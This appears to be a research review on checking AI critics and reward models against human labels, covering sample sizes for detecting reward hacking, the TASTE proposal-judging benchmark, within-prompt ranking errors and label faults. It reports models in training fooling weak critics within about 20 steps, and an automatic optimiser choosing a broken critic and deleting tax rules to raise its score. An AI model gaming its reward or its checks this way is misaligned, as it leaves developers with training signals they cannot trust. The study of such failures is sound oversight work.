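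The number of bad answers in the labeled sample determines how soon a developer will notice reward hacking. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 60% in the share of bad answers that are accepted, each check needs about 40 bad answers. Detecting a rise from 30% to 45% takes about 160. The plan provides about 300 bad answers in total when half of all answers are bad, but only 60 when 10% are. The developer then has to label more responses, ideally from the kinds of prompt where bad answers are most common.

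The first checks against human labels should come early, because the model being trained partly fooled Wang's weakest critics within about 20 steps. Checks should also continue, because some exploitation begins hundreds of steps later. A reasonable schedule would include a check before training, several in the early steps, and more at regular intervals after that, with extra checks whenever the reward or response length jumps.

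If wrong acceptances rise on fresh outputs, the developer can use the old labels to look for the cause by running the critics again on the answers from the first check. If the critics now make more mistakes on those answers, they have changed, perhaps because a provider updated a model. If their verdicts are the same as before, the trained model probably now produces more answers that they misjudge.

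## What comparisons with human judgement have found

How closely a critic can match human labels depends on how closely people agree with one another. Critics and people often agree when a text or a product description determines the answer, as in Verga and colleagues' question-answering task and Scarinci and colleagues' product labels. People agree much less, both with critics and with one another, about which of two open-ended responses is better. On most of Omar and colleagues' preference datasets, agreement between people was too low for a fair test of a critic.

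### Judging research proposals

Choosing between research proposals is even harder. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals for AI safety research, three for each of 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers assigned to each question. The four then split into two pairs, and each pair discussed its disagreements before revising its scores. The benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals, and a model gets a pair right by picking the proposal that a particular researcher preferred.

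In August 2026, the best of 19 models, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched a researcher's label on 60% of the pairs of proposals. Scores from other researchers, who hadn't discussed the proposals with that researcher, matched the label 77% of the time.

The table shows how often one researcher's preference between two proposals for the same question matched the preferences of the researchers in the other pair. The human figure is so high because Baig and colleagues kept only clear preferences.

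| Preferences included | Agreement |
|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% |
| All, after discussion | 49% |
| Strong confidence, before discussion | 59% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion | 68% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion, scores at least two points apart | 83% |

Without selection, the researchers agreed about as often as they would by chance, and discussion alone didn't help. The last row is based on only 18 comparisons.

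A critic can match human labels more often than humans agree with each other. Suppose each researcher picks the better proposal with probability $a$ and they err independently. Two researchers agree with probability $a^2 + (1-a)^2$. If they agree 77% of the time, $a$ is 0.87, so a perfect critic would match 87% of their labels. If they agree 53% of the time, a perfect critic would match 62%, and no amount of training on such labels could show that it was perfect.

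That calculation assumes that one proposal really is better, which may not always be true. Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and had Fable 5 classify 129 disagreements. About a third came from misreadings, unclear text or unfamiliarity with earlier work. Another 44% came from different expectations about what would work or different views on how to weigh importance, novelty and practicality. More careful labelling could remove the first kind of disagreement but not the second.

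Doubtful labels explain only part of Fable 5's low score. Even on the 63 pairs where most of the other researchers' scores supported the label, Fable 5 was right 64% of the time.

### What 92 pairs can show

Sixty per cent of the 92 pairs is about 55, nine more than a model would average by guessing. A guessing model would do at least that well about 4% of the time, but the best of 19 independent guessers would do so about half the time. Fable 5's score may therefore be partly luck. However, the score rose from 48% to 60% as the model reasoned more, and a similar rise occurred when it scored the proposals one at a time, which is some evidence that the result is not only luck.

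The pairs also overlap, because they come from only 50 proposals and four of those appear in ten pairs each. On the 52 pairs without these four, Fable 5 scored 62% and human agreement was about 70%, a gap of 8 points compared with 17 on the full set. Three researchers supplied 79 of the 92 labels, and one of them supplied 38, so the benchmark partly measures whether a model shares the tastes of a few people.

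Models released after Fable 5 scored no higher. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both from July 2026, were right on 51% and 48% of the pairs. With 92 pairs, a model that guesses usually scores between 40% and 60%, so small differences between models mean little. However, none of the 19 models came close to the human score of 77%.

A commenter on the *TASTE* post at the online forum LessWrong argued that both the researchers and the models had too little to work with. The researchers had 150 minutes, including discussion, for every 15 proposals, or ten minutes per proposal. That is short for a decision about four months of someone's work, and more time might change both the labels and the models' scores.

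A model can also disagree with experts without being wrong. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) graded research judgement by results instead of preferences. Models designed experiments for eight AI research problems, a fixed coding agent ran them, and the models were compared on how much computing power they needed to reach a given score. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human expert's attempt on each problem (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). This skill differs from the one *TASTE* tests, because in *TasteVal* the model sees the result of each experiment before choosing the next, while in *TASTE* it has to judge a plan before anyone has tried it. Baig and colleagues also didn't test Opus 5.5, so we don't know how well it predicts experts' opinions, but it can evidently make good research decisions.

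### Ranking across prompts and within a prompt

Landesberg's audit showed that a critic's scores can correlate well with labels overall even when the critic chooses poorly between responses to the same prompt. In an invented example, a person and a critic each score two responses to each of three prompts.

| Prompt | Person's scores for A and B | Critic's scores for A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 9, 8 | 8, 9 |
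| Medium | 6, 5 | 5, 6 |
| Hard | 3, 2 | 2, 3 |

The two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.92 across all six responses. But on all three prompts the critic scores the worse response higher, so training on its scores with GRPO would push the model toward the worse responses.

If the same share $s$ of the variation in both sets of scores lies between prompts, then the overall correlation is

$$r = s\,r_{\text{between}} + (1-s)\,r_{\text{within}}$$

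If $s = 0.7$ and the correlation is 0.9 between prompts but only 0.2 within them, the overall correlation is 0.69. A developer who saw only the overall figure would expect a much better reward than the critic can provide.

*TASTE* reports a real example of the same gap. When Fable 5's prompt included the research questions, it judged 69% of pairs correctly if the two proposals answered different questions, but only 31% if they answered the same one. Other researchers agreed with the labels on 82% of the same-question pairs, so labelling errors don't seem to explain the low score.

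Baig and colleagues traced much of the problem to the models favouring whichever proposal answered the question more directly, even though the instructions said that all the proposals answered it well enough and that only their content should count. When the researchers hid the question, the accuracy of five leading models on same-question pairs rose by an average of 17 points, while their accuracy on the other pairs didn't change.

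This looks like a shared bias. Sixteen of the 19 models, from eight developers in all, scored below 50% on the same-question pairs. There are only 18 such pairs, and models that make the same mistakes aren't independent evidence. Still, a panel drawn from these models would probably have had the same problem. The habit should do less harm in ordinary training, since a developer usually wants the response that answers the prompt.

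The researchers also asked five models which proposal in each pair was more novel. Those answers correlated with the experts' choices at 0.36 to 0.51, but in most cases barely correlated with the models' own choices. The models' choices mostly followed their ratings of importance, which predicted the experts' choices only weakly (0.07 to 0.23). A prompt that gave novelty more weight might therefore match these experts better, though it would need testing on new pairs.

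### A critic tuned on fifteen cases

Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes a critic that rated the quality of software directories from 1 to 5. Senior engineers had scored 15 directories and settled their disagreements by consensus. After tuning on these, the critic matched the engineers' score exactly on 80% of them, but on only 51.9% of the full set of 54.

If the critic still matched 12 of the original 15, it matched 16 of the other 39, or 41%. The tuning probably fitted the 15 examples rather than the engineers' general standards. Fifteen cases are also too few to give a precise figure. Even for a critic that had not been tuned on them, 12 matches out of 15 would give a 95% confidence interval from about 55% to 93%.

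Some of the drop could also come from mistakes by a second AI model, as Wahi acknowledges. The engineers labelled only the original 15 directories. The second model, tuned until its scores were within 0.3 points of theirs on average, labelled the other 39, so nobody knows how often the critic would have matched the engineers on those. There is also no rate of agreement between the engineers to compare the critic with, because consensus scores don't show how often they disagreed at first.

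An earlier failure in the same project shows that agreement can improve even when a critic stops judging. The system automatically rewrote the critic's instructions and kept the version whose scores were closest to the reference labels. One rewrite accidentally replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder, after which the scoring program could not read the critic's replies and silently recorded every score as 3. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, because 3 was closer to the typical human score than the critic's earlier 4s and 5s. The system therefore selected the broken version, even though a constant reward would give a model nothing to learn from.

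### Whether better judgement makes a better reward

*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* found that the critic that matches reference labels most often doesn't always produce the best trained model. The researchers trained two small Qwen models to answer medical and scientific questions, using a critic to check each answer against a rubric. In some runs the critic marked each criterion true or false, and in others it rated each one from 0 to 10.

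With GPT-OSS-20B as the critic, the ratings were less accurate than the true-or-false verdicts in all four settings, but training on them produced the better model in seven of eight comparisons. This is probably because ratings cause fewer ties. Three equally weighted true-or-false criteria allow only four scores, so some of the eight responses in a group must tie. Three ratings from 0 to 10 allow 31 scores. A somewhat less accurate critic can therefore be more useful if it separates responses to which a coarser one gives the same score.

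The advantage was small. On a scale from 0 to 1, the largest gain was 0.032 and the others were at most 0.019. With a weaker critic, Qwen2.5-3B, ratings did better in only three of eight comparisons.

In two other tests in the same study, more accurate critics also tended to produce better models. Checking all the criteria in one call made the critic less accurate in seven of eight settings, and the resulting models did better in only six of 16 comparisons. Giving the verdict before the explanation was the most accurate order in five of eight settings, and training with it produced the best model in 12 of 16 comparisons. In Wang's experiments with mathematics problems, too, critics that distinguished right answers from wrong ones more reliably were generally harder to fool.

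Wahi found that order had the opposite effect. Asking for the explanation first raised exact matches from 23 to 28 of the 54 directories, after four rounds of rewriting the rubric had brought no improvement. The difference may be due to the choice of critics, since Wahi used frontier models, and a small model's explanation can lead it to a wrong judgement. But the gain was only five directories, so chance could also have played a part.

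None of this directly shows whether agreement with people predicts a good reward. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* treated the majority verdict of three AI models as correct, and one of those three also graded the trained models. A critic that disagreed with the majority might have been closer to what people wanted.

### When the human label is the one at fault

Human experts have caught serious faults that critics missed. In one of Wahi's cases, a program kept reserving memory without releasing it, which would eventually make it crash. The critic praised the program's conventional style and rated its robustness 4 out of 5, while the human expert rated it 1. Style can also sway people, though the two people who judged Soumik's formatting pairs favoured markdown less than most of the critics did. Kohli's comparison suggests that human labellers share some errors, but fewer than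 critics do.

Labels can also go wrong after people have written them. In Wahi's work on contracts, a software fault changed some reviewers' "violation" labels to "no violation". An AI system then lost points for correctly reporting missing tax clauses, and the automatic optimiser deleted the tax rules from the system's instructions to raise the score. Another label marked an ordinary full stop as a serious breach of contract.

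A disagreement between a critic and a label is therefore a reason to recheck the item, not proof that the critic is wrong. Suppose a critic disagrees with the labels on 20 of 100 items, and a second group of experts, who don't know which verdict came from whom, sides with the critic on eight of those 20. The critic's known errors fall from 20 to 12. But the experts should also review some of the other 80 items, because the critic and the labeller may have made the same mistake.
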